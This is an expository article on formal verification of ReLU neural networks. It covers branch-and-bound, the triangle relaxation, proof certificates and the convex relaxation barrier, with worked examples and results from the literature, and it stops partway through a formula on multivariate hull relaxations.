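# The convex relaxation barrier and the size of branch-and-bound trees in neural network verification

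## What does a verifier bound, and when can it stop splitting?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a specified set. Testing can only sample such a set. For example, a photograph whose pixels may each change slightly in brightness has an enormous number of variants, and a network that classifies a million of them correctly may still misclassify another. A verifier is a program that takes the network, the set of inputs and the requirement, and tries either to prove that the requirement holds for every input in the set or to find one that violates it.

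Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The number z is the neuron's pre-activation. The neuron is on when z is positive and off when z is negative. If the state of every neuron is fixed, the network is a linear function of its input, and finding its smallest value is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely. But the states change from input to input, and there are very many combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every case.

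A verifier also needs the requirement in a form it can compute with. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) reduce every problem to checking whether a network's single output, f(x), stays above zero for all inputs x in a bounded region. Suppose an image classifier must always score "cat" above "dog" when no pixel of a given image changes by more than a small amount ε. The region is then the set of images within ε of the original at every pixel, and one extra layer computes f by subtracting the dog score from the cat score. If several quantities must all stay positive, f is the smallest of them, which a few additional ReLUs can compute.

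The verifier has to determine whether the minimum of f over the region is positive. A proven positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to show that it is, so the verifier does not need to compute the minimum itself.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, call a verifier sound if it never proves a false property, and complete if it can prove any true one. Some tools lack one of these properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an entrant, SuperSimple, that is incomplete by design. It searches for a counterexample, computes one round of lower bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither step gives an answer. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of the network's outputs from samples, and its developer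 acknowledges that the resulting proofs are unsound because the true range may be wider than the estimate. The organisers treat unsoundness as the worse defect, since a correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Completeness assumes unlimited time, so a complete verifier can still time out.

### Pre-activation bounds and the triangle

A verifier first computes pre-activation bounds, which are a lower limit l and an upper limit u on each pre-activation z that hold for every input in the region. Interval arithmetic does this with little computation. To get the largest possible weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each variable with a positive weight and the lower limit of each variable with a negative weight. For the smallest sum, it does the reverse. If z = x1 − x2 and both inputs lie between 0 and 1, then z lies between −1 and 1. Because this method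 ignores how the variables depend on one another, its bounds can become very loose in deep networks. Linear programs give tighter bounds but take more computation.

If u is at or below zero, the neuron is off for every input in the region, and if l is at or above zero, it is on for every input. Either way it is linear, so it causes no difficulty. A neuron with l below zero and u above zero is unstable, meaning it may be off or on depending on the input.

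The graph of an unstable ReLU is a line with a bend in it, which a linear program cannot represent. The usual remedy is a relaxation, meaning a larger, convex set that contains everything the network can really do and over which a lower bound is easy to compute. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities on its pre-activation z and its output a:

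- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With z between −1 and 1, the third inequality becomes a ≤ (z + 1)/2. The permitted pairs (z, a) then fill a triangle with corners at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives the triangle relaxation its name. Two of the triangle's sides are the graph of the ReLU, and the neuron can't produce any of the other points. At z = 0, for example, the neuron outputs 0, but the relaxation allows any output from 0 to 1/2.

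The relaxation only adds possibilities, so its minimum can lie below the true minimum but never above it, which makes the bound sound. The triangle is a single-neuron relaxation, because it constrains each output using only that neuron's own pre-activation. No other single-neuron relaxation is tighter, and some are much looser. The early verifier Reluplex, as Bunel and colleagues present it, used a constant upper bound, a ≤ u, where the triangle uses a sloping one.

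### Branch-and-bound

A negative bound for the whole region is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the relaxation may be too loose. Branch-and-bound then splits the problem into parts and computes a bound for each. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes this combination of case splitting and bounding as the basis of most modern verifiers, and the top three tools in the 2026 competition all use it. The procedure keeps a list of open subproblems, initially just the original problem, and repeats four steps.

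1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on f over it, using a relaxation.
2. If the bound is above zero, close the subproblem. The property holds there.
3. Otherwise, look for a counterexample by running the real network on a promising input, such as the one at which the relaxation reached its minimum. If the output is zero or less, the property is false and the search is over.
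4. If no counterexample turns up, choose an unstable neuron and split the subproblem in two. One part assumes that the neuron is off (z ≤ 0 and a = 0), the other that it is on (z ≥ 0 and a = z). Both go on the list.

The subproblems are the nodes of a tree. The original problem is the root, and the nodes that the verifier does not split are the leaves. If the verifier empties its list of subproblems without finding a counterexample, the property is true.

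Lu and Kumar (2019) explain in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* that splitting helps because it removes the relaxation of the chosen neuron in both children. Each half of the bent line is straight, so each child can use the exact relation between z and a instead of the triangle. The new condition on the sign of z may also narrow the range of other neurons, and sometimes it stabilises a few of them. The choice of neuron matters a good deal. Lu and Kumar trained a second neural network to make it, and needed roughly half as many branches as the best hand-written rule they compared against. Some verifiers split the input region instead, which works well with a handful of inputs and poorly with thousands.

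Splitting must end because the network has finitely many neurons. Each split fixes one more unstable neuron, so no path can be longer than the number of neurons that were unstable at the root. At the end of a full-length path, every neuron is fixed and the network is linear on the remaining inputs. If no input produces that combination of neuron states, there is nothing left to prove at that node. Otherwise, a linear program returns the true minimum, and the verifier closes the node if the minimum is positive. If it is not, the input that attains it is a counterexample. This argument assumes a bounding method that fully enforces the sign conditions from the splits. A cruder method might still return a negative bound when every neuron is fixed, and the verifier would then have to call a linear-program solver to finish.

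The guarantee is weak in practice. With N unstable neurons the tree can have up to 2^N leaves, which is more than a thousand trillion for just fifty neurons. Branch-and-bound is usable because most paths stop early. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the search as finding a boundary across the tree, which marks where the bound first turns positive on each path. Splitting beyond the boundary is unnecessary, since a child's bound is at least as good as its parent's. The depth of the boundary, and so the size of the tree, depends on the bounds.

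### Margin, gap and shortfall in a two-input example

Three quantities describe how far a node is from closing. The margin is the true minimum of f over the input region, that is, the amount by which a true property holds. The relaxation gap is the true minimum minus the lower bound that the relaxation gives. The shortfall is how far the lower bound lies below zero, and it equals the gap minus the margin. A node closes when its gap is smaller than its margin. (For a node further down the tree, the minimum in question is the one over that node's own part of the problem.)

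Take f(x1, x2) = 1.2 − max(x1, x2), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The property "f stays above zero" means that neither input reaches 1.2. It holds because the maximum is at most 1, so the true minimum of f, which is the margin, is 0.2.

A verifier sees this function as a ReLU network, and the maximum of two numbers is easy to write with a ReLU:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).

The ReLU adds x1 − x2 when x1 is larger, which makes the sum x1, and adds nothing when x2 is larger. The general formula in Bunel and colleagues also applies a ReLU to x2, but x2 is never negative here, so that ReLU returns x2 unchanged and can be omitted. Let z = x1 − x2 be the pre-activation and a the ReLU's output, so that f = 1.2 − x2 − a. Interval arithmetic puts z between −1 and 1, so the neuron is unstable and the triangle relaxation applies.

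To make f small, the linear program makes x2 + a as large as it can. The sloping side of the triangle gives a ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and therefore

x2 + a ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5.

The lower bound on f is 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, attained at x1 = x2 = 1. There the true maximum is 1, but the triangle lets the ReLU output 1/2 when its pre-activation is 0, and the relaxed "maximum" of 1 and 1 comes out as 1.5. The gap is 0.2 − (−0.3) = 0.5 and the shortfall is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. (With Reluplex's flat lid, a ≤ 1, the bound would have been −0.8.)

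The root stays open, so the verifier runs the real network at (1, 1) and gets 0.2, which is not a counterexample. A tool that stopped here would have to return "unknown" even though the property is easy to check, so branch-and-bound splits the neuron.

| Node | What it assumes | f at this node | Lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | a lies in the triangle | 1.2 − x2 − a | −0.3 | split |
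| Off | x1 ≤ x2 and a = 0 | 1.2 − x2 | 0.2 | closed |
| On | x1 ≥ x2 and a = x1 − x2 | 1.2 − x1 | 0.2 | closed |

Both children have a lower bound of 0.2. This bound is exact because the only unstable neuron is fixed in each child. The finished tree has two leaves.

Changing the constant in f changes the margin but leaves the gap at the root at 0.5, because the true minimum and the bound move by the same amount. With 1.6 in place of 1.2, the margin is 0.6, which exceeds the gap, so the root's bound is 0.1 and the verifier never has to split. With 1.05, the margin is only 0.05 and the shortfall grows to 0.45, but one split is still enough because it removes the entire gap. With 0.9, the property is false, and the test at (1, 1) shows this immediately with an output of −0.1. In a network with thousands of unstable neurons, a single split usually removes only a small part of the gap.

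### The finished tree as a proof

For each input in the region, a given neuron is either off or on. The two children of a split therefore cover everything their parent covered, so after repeated splits the leaves still cover the whole region. If f is positive on every leaf, it is positive everywhere. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) formalizes this as a proof system, with one rule that allows splits and another that closes a node when a checkable bound shows that the margin there is nonnegative.

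A bound can be checked if the verifier records the multipliers that derive it from the linear constraints at the leaf. Scaling each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results should show that f is at least some positive number. In the off leaf above, adding x2 ≤ 1 to a ≤ 0 gives x2 + a ≤ 1, hence f ≥ 0.2. In the on leaf, x2 + a = x1, and x1 ≤ 1 gives the same bound. Whoever checks the sum doesn't need to know or trust the method that produced the multipliers, because any non-negative multipliers on the inequalities give a valid bound, though poorly chosen ones give a weak bound.

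Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, built this into the verifier Marabou. Their version adds "the output is bad" to the constraints and shows that each leaf is then contradictory, which comes to the same thing. In their worked example the first neuron receives x1 − x2, the second receives −2 times the first one's output, and the second one's output is the result. With x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1, can the result lie between 0.25 and 0.5? Three leaves rule it out:

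- The first neuron cannot be off, since x1 − x2 is at least 1.
- If the first is on and the second off, the result is 0, which is too small.
- If both are on, the second neuron's pre-activation would have to be positive, yet it is at most −2.

Each of these contradictions has a short certificate. Two are lists of multipliers, which exist by Farkas' lemma, and the third identifies the variable whose limits conflict. The proof printed in *PICID* (2025) is smaller still, with a root, one split and two leaves, the same shape as the tree for 1.2 − max(x1, x2).

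The checker has a much easier job than the verifier. It confirms that the root matches the original question, walks down the tree to make sure that each split covers both states of a neuron, and redoes the arithmetic at each leaf. It also confirms any tighter bounds that the verifier deduced along the way. Checking is useful because verifiers are complicated programs with bugs, and because they use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds. On a set of networks for aircraft collision avoidance, Isac and colleagues checked over 1.46 million leaves from 113 proofs. The certificate failed at 77 of them. A slower and more exact solver then confirmed that all 77 leaves were contradictory, so Marabou's conclusions were right even where its certificates were wrong. Recording the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Since the checker is also a program, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep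 Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) proves a checker correct inside a theorem prover.

Few verifiers write out such proofs so far, partly because of the proofs' size. A counterexample is a short proof that a property is false. For true properties, Isac and colleagues note that a method that always produced polynomial-size proofs would establish that NP = coNP, a major open problem in complexity theory, and such a method may well be impossible. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) cut proof size by 37% to 82% on average by discarding intermediate deductions that the final argument never used. They could not discard leaves in the same way, because the proof needs a contradiction at every leaf.

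## Why do all single-neuron relaxations stop at the same bound?

Each leaf of a finished tree needs a lower bound above zero, so a verifier with tighter bounds can stop splitting sooner. In 2018 and 2019, researchers published several fast methods for computing such bounds, including Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and a method by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter. Their derivations are quite different, but *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that all of them are versions of a single relaxation. The best version of that relaxation gives a bound called the convex relaxation barrier. A method that relaxes each neuron separately can reach this bound but cannot improve on it.

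### The tightest relaxation of one neuron at a time

The exact verification problem is to minimise f subject to two kinds of constraint. The linear constraints define the pre-activations, and a relaxation can keep them as they are. The nonlinear constraints are a = σ(z), one for each neuron, where σ is the activation function. These make the problem hard. Salman and colleagues replace each of them with a pair of inequalities:

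lower(z) ≤ a ≤ upper(z)

Here "lower" is a convex (bowl-shaped) function that stays at or below σ between l and u, and "upper" is a concave (dome-shaped) function that stays at or above it. The region between them is therefore a convex set.

Of the many pairs of functions that qualify, the tightest is the greatest convex function below σ and the smallest concave function above it. The region between them is the convex hull of σ's graph, the smallest convex set that contains the graph. For a ReLU, the lower function is max(0, z) itself, since it is already convex. The upper function is the line joining the ends of the graph at z = l and z = u. The two functions bound the triangle that Ehlers had proposed two years earlier.

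The size of the triangle depends on the pre-activation bounds. With u = 1, raising l from −1 to −0.2 lowers the highest output allowed at z = 0 from 1/2 to 1/6. The best single-neuron relaxation therefore also needs the best pre-activation bounds. Salman and colleagues compute these layer by layer, treating each neuron as the output of a smaller network. For each neuron, they solve two linear programs, which minimise and maximise its pre-activation over the triangles of all earlier layers. They call this procedure LP-ALL.

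We can show by induction over the layers that no single-neuron method can beat LP-ALL. The pre-activations in the first hidden layer are linear functions of the input, so LP-ALL finds their exact ranges. Now suppose that LP-ALL's bounds are at least as tight as another method's up to some layer. LP-ALL's triangles in those layers then lie inside the other method's convex sets. LP-ALL therefore optimises the next layer's pre-activations over a subset of the other method's feasible set, so its bounds there are at least as tight too. The same reasoning applies to f at the last layer.

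### A network that always outputs zero

A small network shows how even the best single-neuron relaxation can fail. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, with a separate neuron computing each term. The output is zero for every input.

Let a1 and a2 be the outputs of the two neurons. To minimize a1 − a2, the linear program sets a1 to the lower edge of its triangle, max(0, x), and a2 to the upper edge of its triangle, (x + 1)/2. The difference is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 0 − 1/2 = −0.5. The lower bound is therefore −0.5, while the true minimum is 0.

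Better pre-activation bounds would not help, because −1 to 1 is already the exact range of x. The relaxation omits the fact that a1 = a2, which a single-neuron relaxation cannot express because it involves two neurons. The error also has no upper limit, since multiplying the output by 100 leaves the function at zero but moves the bound to −50. A trained network is unlikely to contain exact duplicates, but all neurons in a layer take their inputs from the same previous layer, so their outputs depend on one another in less obvious ways, and the relaxation discards that information too.

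### Why the fast methods are special cases

Solving two linear programs for every neuron is slow. The fast methods avoid linear programs by allowing only one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the triangle's upper side. The triangle's lower boundary bends, so one line cannot match it, and the methods instead use a ≥ αz, which is sound for any slope α between 0 and 1.

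With one line on each side, a verifier can compute a bound by substitution:

1. Write f as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive coefficient with its lower line, and each output that has a negative coefficient with its upper line. This gives a lower bound on f that is linear in the layer's pre-activations.
3. Write those pre-activations in terms of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
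4. Find the minimum over the input region. When each input may move by at most ε, every input simply moves by ε in whichever direction lowers the bound.

The verifier runs the same procedure on every earlier neuron to get l and u, so the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify use the same slope for the lower and upper lines, while CROWN and DeepPoly let the slopes differ. CROWN and DeepPoly usually set the lower slope to 0 or 1, depending on l and u (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023, *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*). DeepZ computes the same bounds as Fast-Lin, and DeepPoly computes the same bounds as CROWN. Interval arithmetic also belongs to this family, with constant bounds above and below.

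For the network that always outputs zero, substitution gives f ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2. The table shows what each choice of α gives when z is between −1 and 1.

| Method | Lower limit on a | Upper limit on a | Bound on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or z | (z + 1)/2 | −1 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | z/2 | (z + 1)/2 | −0.5 |
| Triangle | 0 and z | (z + 1)/2 | −0.5 |

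Fast-Lin gives a tighter bound than CROWN here, although CROWN is usually tighter because it can choose the slope. No slope α can give a bound above −0.5, because αx − (x + 1)/2 equals −0.5 at x = 0 for every α.

### Why duality offers no way round

Wong and Kolter instead derived their method from the dual problem. To form a dual, one removes constraints from a minimisation problem and adds each to the objective, multiplied by a number. For any permitted choice of multipliers, the minimum of the new objective is a lower bound on the original minimum. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that give the highest such bound. (The multipliers that certify a leaf in a recorded proof are used in the same way.) Salman and colleagues show that if each neuron has one line above and one below, setting the multipliers greedily from the last layer backwards gives the substitution procedure again.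 Their version of the procedure reproduces Wong and Kolter's algorithm exactly.

Better multipliers than the greedy choice may raise the bound, but not past the ceiling, because a dual bound never exceeds the minimum of the relaxed problem. Theorem 4.1 of Salman and colleagues shows that the best dual bound equals this minimum. For ReLU networks, this follows from standard linear programming duality, but the theorem is needed for curved activation functions such as tanh.

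The usual proof of such a result requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and a relaxed network may not have one. For instance, a neuron with zero weights and a constant of −1 always has z = −1. If the verifier works with the bounds −1 and 1, the lower and upper functions meet at z = −1, so no value lies strictly between them. Salman and colleagues instead loosen every constraint slightly and follow the effect through the layers. The minimum falls by at most a constant times the amount of loosening, because the lower and upper functions have limited slope. Since the problem is convex, there is then a linear function of the loosening that never exceeds the minimum and equals it when nothing is loosened. The coefficients of that function are the optimal multipliers.

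A more promising idea is to take the dual of the exact problem, which contains the true ReLU and no triangle at all. Dvijotham and co-authors had proposed this in 2018. Theorem 4.2 shows that it gives the same bound as the dual of the best single-neuron relaxation. Once the multipliers are in place, the problem falls apart into small independent problems, one for each neuron. Each of them asks for the z between l and u that minimises

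μz − λσ(z),

where μ and λ are multipliers. This is a linear function of the pair (z, a), minimised over the graph of the ReLU. Over the whole triangle, a linear function reaches its minimum at a corner, and all three corners, (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), lie on the graph. The minimum is therefore the same with the triangle as with the true ReLU. The general proof uses the corresponding fact for curved functions, which is that a linear function has the same minimum over a set as over the set's convex hull.

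Corollary 4.3 combines the two theorems to show that the best single-neuron relaxation and the dual of the exact problem give the same bound for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling with non-overlapping windows. For the network that always outputs zero, the exact minimum is 0, but the best dual bound is −0.5.

### Methods that seem to beat the linear program

A year later, *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported that a method without linear programs can produce tighter bounds than a linear program. The method, now usually called α-CROWN, starts from CROWN and treats each lower slope α as adjustable. It improves the slopes step by step with gradients on a graphics processor, and it can stop at any time because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

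The linear program in this comparison is weaker than LP-ALL, so the result is consistent with the barrier. Verifiers of that period typically computed the pre-activation bounds once with a fast method, fixed them, and solved a linear program only for the output. Salman and colleagues call this LP-LAST. With the same pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the same value as the linear program, as Xu and colleagues point out. α-CROWN can beat LP-LAST because it also adjusts the slopes used to compute the pre-activation bounds, which makes the triangles smaller. Each of those bounds still comes from relaxing neurons one at a time, so none can be tighter than LP-ALL's, and neither can the final bound. In the network that always outputs zero, α-CROWN would find α = 1/2 and stop at −0.5.

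*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to the nodes of a branch-and-bound tree. CROWN cannot use the conditions that splits add, such as z ≥ 0. β-CROWN gives each such condition its own multiplier, β, and optimises it along with the slopes. Wang and colleagues again report better bounds than typical linear programs, and those programs again have fixed pre-activation bounds.

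However, splitting can raise the barrier. Each node is a new problem with fewer triangles, and its barrier is at least as high as its parent's. The lowest bound among the open nodes can therefore rise above what any single-neuron relaxation could prove at the root. Wang and colleagues use this to turn their complete verifier into an incomplete one by stopping the search early and reporting that lowest bound. On several networks, this verified more images than relaxations designed to exceed the barrier.

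### Where the looseness comes from, and what lies outside the framework

Salman and colleagues name three sources of looseness. First, the relaxation lets a layer's pre-activations vary independently within their bounds, although they usually depend on one another. In the network that always outputs zero, the two pre-activations are equal, yet the triangles allow every pair of values between −1 and 1. Second, errors build up with depth, because loose bounds in an early layer enlarge that layer's triangles, which loosens the bounds of later layers. Third, each unstable ReLU adds its own error, which a verifier can remove by splitting that neuron.

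A method that addresses any of these problems may pass the barrier. Semidefinite relaxations do so in some cases. They rewrite each ReLU as quadratic constraints and relax those, so they can represent interactions between neurons in a layer. When a layer has only one neuron, though, the triangle can give a tighter bound. Salman and colleagues also exclude from their framework a relaxation by Anderson and co-authors that treats a ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses this idea, the multivariate hull of a neuron, to build fast verifiers. The paper also calls its relaxation "single-neuron" because it handles one ReLU at a time. The barrier applies only to the narrower sense used here, in which the constraints on a neuron's output involve nothing but its own pre-activation.

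### Can a different network for the same function avoid the problem?

The network that always outputs zero can easily be fixed by replacing it with the constant 0. More generally, many networks compute the same function, and the triangle relaxation may be exact for one of them and loose for another. If every function had a network with exact bounds, people could avoid the barrier by building networks differently. Baader and colleagues studied which functions have such a network. They call the analysis of a network precise if the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

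Every convex piecewise linear function of one input has a network with precise triangle bounds, and so does every piecewise linear function of one input that only rises or only falls. For example, the absolute value is convex and can be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). On the interval from −1 to 1, its triangle upper bound is (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1, which is exact.

With two inputs, the answer changes. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x1, x2) with precise triangle bounds. The function is convex, and it never falls when an input rises, so anyone can read off its range on a box from two corners. The proof assumes that a precise network exists and simplifies it until a contradiction appears:

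1. A finite ReLU network divides the plane into finitely many regions and is linear on each. Somewhere on the diagonal x1 = x2 there must be a point with a small neighbourhood in which each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal. The rest of the proof takes place in this neighbourhood, which one can shift and rescale as needed.
2. A ReLU that never switches there is linear, so the surrounding weights can absorb it.
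3. The remaining ReLUs all bend at the same place, where z = x1 − x2 is zero. A weighted sum of such ReLUs equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α, and the triangle bounds of this shorter expression are at least as tight. The same holds for a ReLU applied to such a sum. Repeating the replacement removes one layer after another.
4. What remains is a constant, a linear term and one ReLU of x1 − x2. To agree with the maximum everywhere, it must be x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2).
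5. On the unit square, the triangle upper bound of this expression is 3/2, as in the earlier example, and the true maximum is 1.

No replacement made the bounds looser, so the bounds on the original network cannot have been precise either. Because the triangle is the tightest single-neuron relaxation, the result also applies to all the others.

The theorem rules out a network that works for every box, but a suitable network can exist for one particular box. On the unit square, the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x2 − ReLU(x1 − x2)) also computes the maximum, and its triangle bounds are exactly 0 and 1, because the outer ReLU is never negative and so the output cannot exceed 1. But adding this outer ReLU requires knowing the exact upper bound for that box beforehand, and the benefit does not carry over to other boxes. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the outer ReLU has no effect and the upper bound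 is 0.75 instead of 0.5.

Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, conclude from this that training with a single-neuron relaxation can't produce a network that computes even a simple function of several inputs and has exact bounds throughout, however it adjusts the weights. They suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations instead, and leave practical algorithms to future work.

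### How far the ceiling lies from the truth

The theorems and small examples don't show how much the barrier weakens verification of trained networks, so Salman and colleagues measured this by running LP-ALL on image classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). By their rough count, ten images and a network with 10,000 neurons require about 100,000 linear programs, which would take about eleven days at ten seconds each. They used a cluster of 1,000 machines, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

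They trained the networks in three ways. Normal training only rewards correct answers on the training images. Adversarial training uses images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that follows the network's gradients towards a wrong answer. Certification training minimises a loss computed from Wong and Kolter's bound, so it favours networks for which that bound is good.

The first experiment, on MNIST, concerns robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, or would misclassify after some change of at most ε per pixel. Each successful attack proves that an image counts towards this error, so attacks give a lower bound on it, and proofs of robustness give an upper bound. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, with a time limit of one hour. If the solver runs out of time on some images, their status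 remains open and it gives only a range for the error. The table lists all the networks they tested this way. Network A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and network B has two of 100.

| Training | Network | ε | Ordinary test error | Robust error, exact solver | Upper limit from LP-ALL | Upper limit from Wong–Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | B | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
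| Adversarial | B | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | B | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Adversarial | A | 0.1 | 4.18% | 14.36–30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| Normal | B | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | B | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Normal | B | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Certification | B | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
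| Certification | B | 0.2 | 15.72% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Certification | B | 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Certification | B | 0.4 | 67.97% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

On the adversarially trained network B at ε = 0.1, the exact solver proved 65.6% of the images robust, Wong and Kolter's fast method proved 28.7%, and the best possible single-neuron relaxation proved 38.4%. The best relaxation thus gains about ten percentage points over the fast method, but it still misses at least 27% of the images, which are robust but which no single-neuron relaxation can prove robust without splitting.

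Some rows are less informative. For the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, the solver could only place the robust error between 53% and 94%, so the four-point gap between its upper bound and LP-ALL's may reflect the one-hour time limit more than the relaxation.

In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which a network is safe around a given image. PGD gives an upper bound on this radius and a relaxation gives a lower bound. On MNIST, for normally and adversarially trained networks, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. For a small convolutional network with normal training, PGD succeeded at 0.053 on average and LP-ALL certified 0.019. For untrained networks with random weights, the ratio was two to three. These figures are rougher than those in the table because they rest on ten images per dataset and because PGD may miss adversarial examples,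 in which case the certified radius is closer to the true one than the gap suggests.

In Salman and colleagues' results, errors also build up with depth. For adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the median share of the attack's radius that LP-ALL fails to certify rose from 33% with two hidden layers to 64% with nine. With normal training, it rose from 46% to 57%.

The difference between LP-LAST and LP-ALL in the same experiment indicates how much a method such as α-CROWN can gain by improving the pre-activation bounds. On a normally trained network with nine layers of 500 neurons, the uncertified share was 75% for Wong and Kolter's method, 73% for LP-LAST and 63% for LP-ALL, so most of the improvement came from better pre-activation bounds. On other networks LP-LAST and LP-ALL certified the same radius, although the search was too coarse to detect small differences.

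These measurements date from 2019, and the networks were small even then. The exact solver's ranges are the most likely to be out of date, because a faster complete verifier could settle more images and narrow those ranges. A newer single-neuron method could match the LP-ALL column on these networks but could not improve on it, because each entry comes from the exact optimum of a fixed problem.

### How training changes the gap

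The results are very different for the networks trained for certification. The exact solver finished within its one-hour limit on every image, so their robust error is known exactly, and LP-ALL's bound was within 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points of it. The barrier still applies to these networks, but training has made the relaxation nearly exact for them.

At ε = 0.1 this reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly. The network misclassified 4.09% of unaltered digits, against 3.33% for the adversarially trained network. Its robust error was 14.45%, which is below the solver's lower bound of 16.25% for the adversarially trained network. Ordinary accuracy falls steeply as ε grows. At ε = 0.3 the network misclassified 39% of unaltered digits, and a tight proof about such a network is of limited use.

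On CIFAR-10 the benefit was much less clear. Salman and colleagues trained each of four convolutional networks in all three ways. Certification training gave a smaller gap than normal training on three of the four, but a smaller gap than adversarial training on only two. On one network, the uncertified share of the radius was 44% after normal training, 25% after adversarial training and 43% after certification training.

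A tighter relaxation does not necessarily improve training. Baader and colleagues report that the leading certification-training methods of 2023 all relied on interval arithmetic, the loosest relaxation in the family. They cite work by Jovanović and co-authors, which attributes this to optimisation, because tighter relaxations produce loss functions that are harder to minimise. Interval-based training strongly constrains the network and considerably lowers its ordinary accuracy. Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations would allow better networks if researchers could solve the optimisation problem, but they do not prove this.

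## What is gained by relaxing a neuron over all its inputs?

The triangle relaxation describes a neuron with two numbers, its pre-activation z and its output a. Many inputs produce the same z, and the triangle allows the same outputs for all of them. In the two-input maximum, for example, z = x1 − x2 is zero at (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and the triangle allows a = 1/2 at all three points. Any convex relaxation must allow this value at (0.5, 0.5), because that point lies halfway between (1, 0), where the neuron outputs 1, and (0, 1), where it outputs 0. But a relaxation doesn't have to allow it at (1, 1), where the linear program attains its bound of −0.3.

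A relaxation can tell these points apart if it keeps x1 and x2 as separate variables. The tightest such relaxation is the multivariate hull, the convex hull of a ReLU's output together with all of its inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) developed it for solvers that handle whole-number variables. The paper gives each ReLU an extra variable, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. This formulation is "ideal", meaning that if the solver lets the extra variable take fractional values, the result for a single neuron is exactly the convex hull. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Christian Tjandraatmadja and co-authors) eliminated the extra variable and described the hull using only the neuron's inputs and output, so that fast verifiers could use it too.

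### The inequalities that define the hull

Suppose a neuron computes z = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, where no weight is zero and each input xi lies between known limits. In the first layer the xi are the network's own inputs, and in later layers they are outputs of earlier neurons. The main theorem of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues needs a few definitions:

- pi is the end of xi's range that makes z smallest. It is the lower limit if wi is positive and the upper limit if wi is negative.
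- qi is the opposite end of the range.
- I is a set of inputs, and ℓ(I) is the value of z when the inputs in I are at pi and all the others are at qi.
- h is one more input, chosen so that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but adding h to I makes ℓ negative.

For an unstable neuron, the hull contains every point within the input limits that satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and, for each possible pair of I and h,

a ≤ Σ wi(xi − pi) + ℓ(I) · (xh − ph)/(qh − ph),

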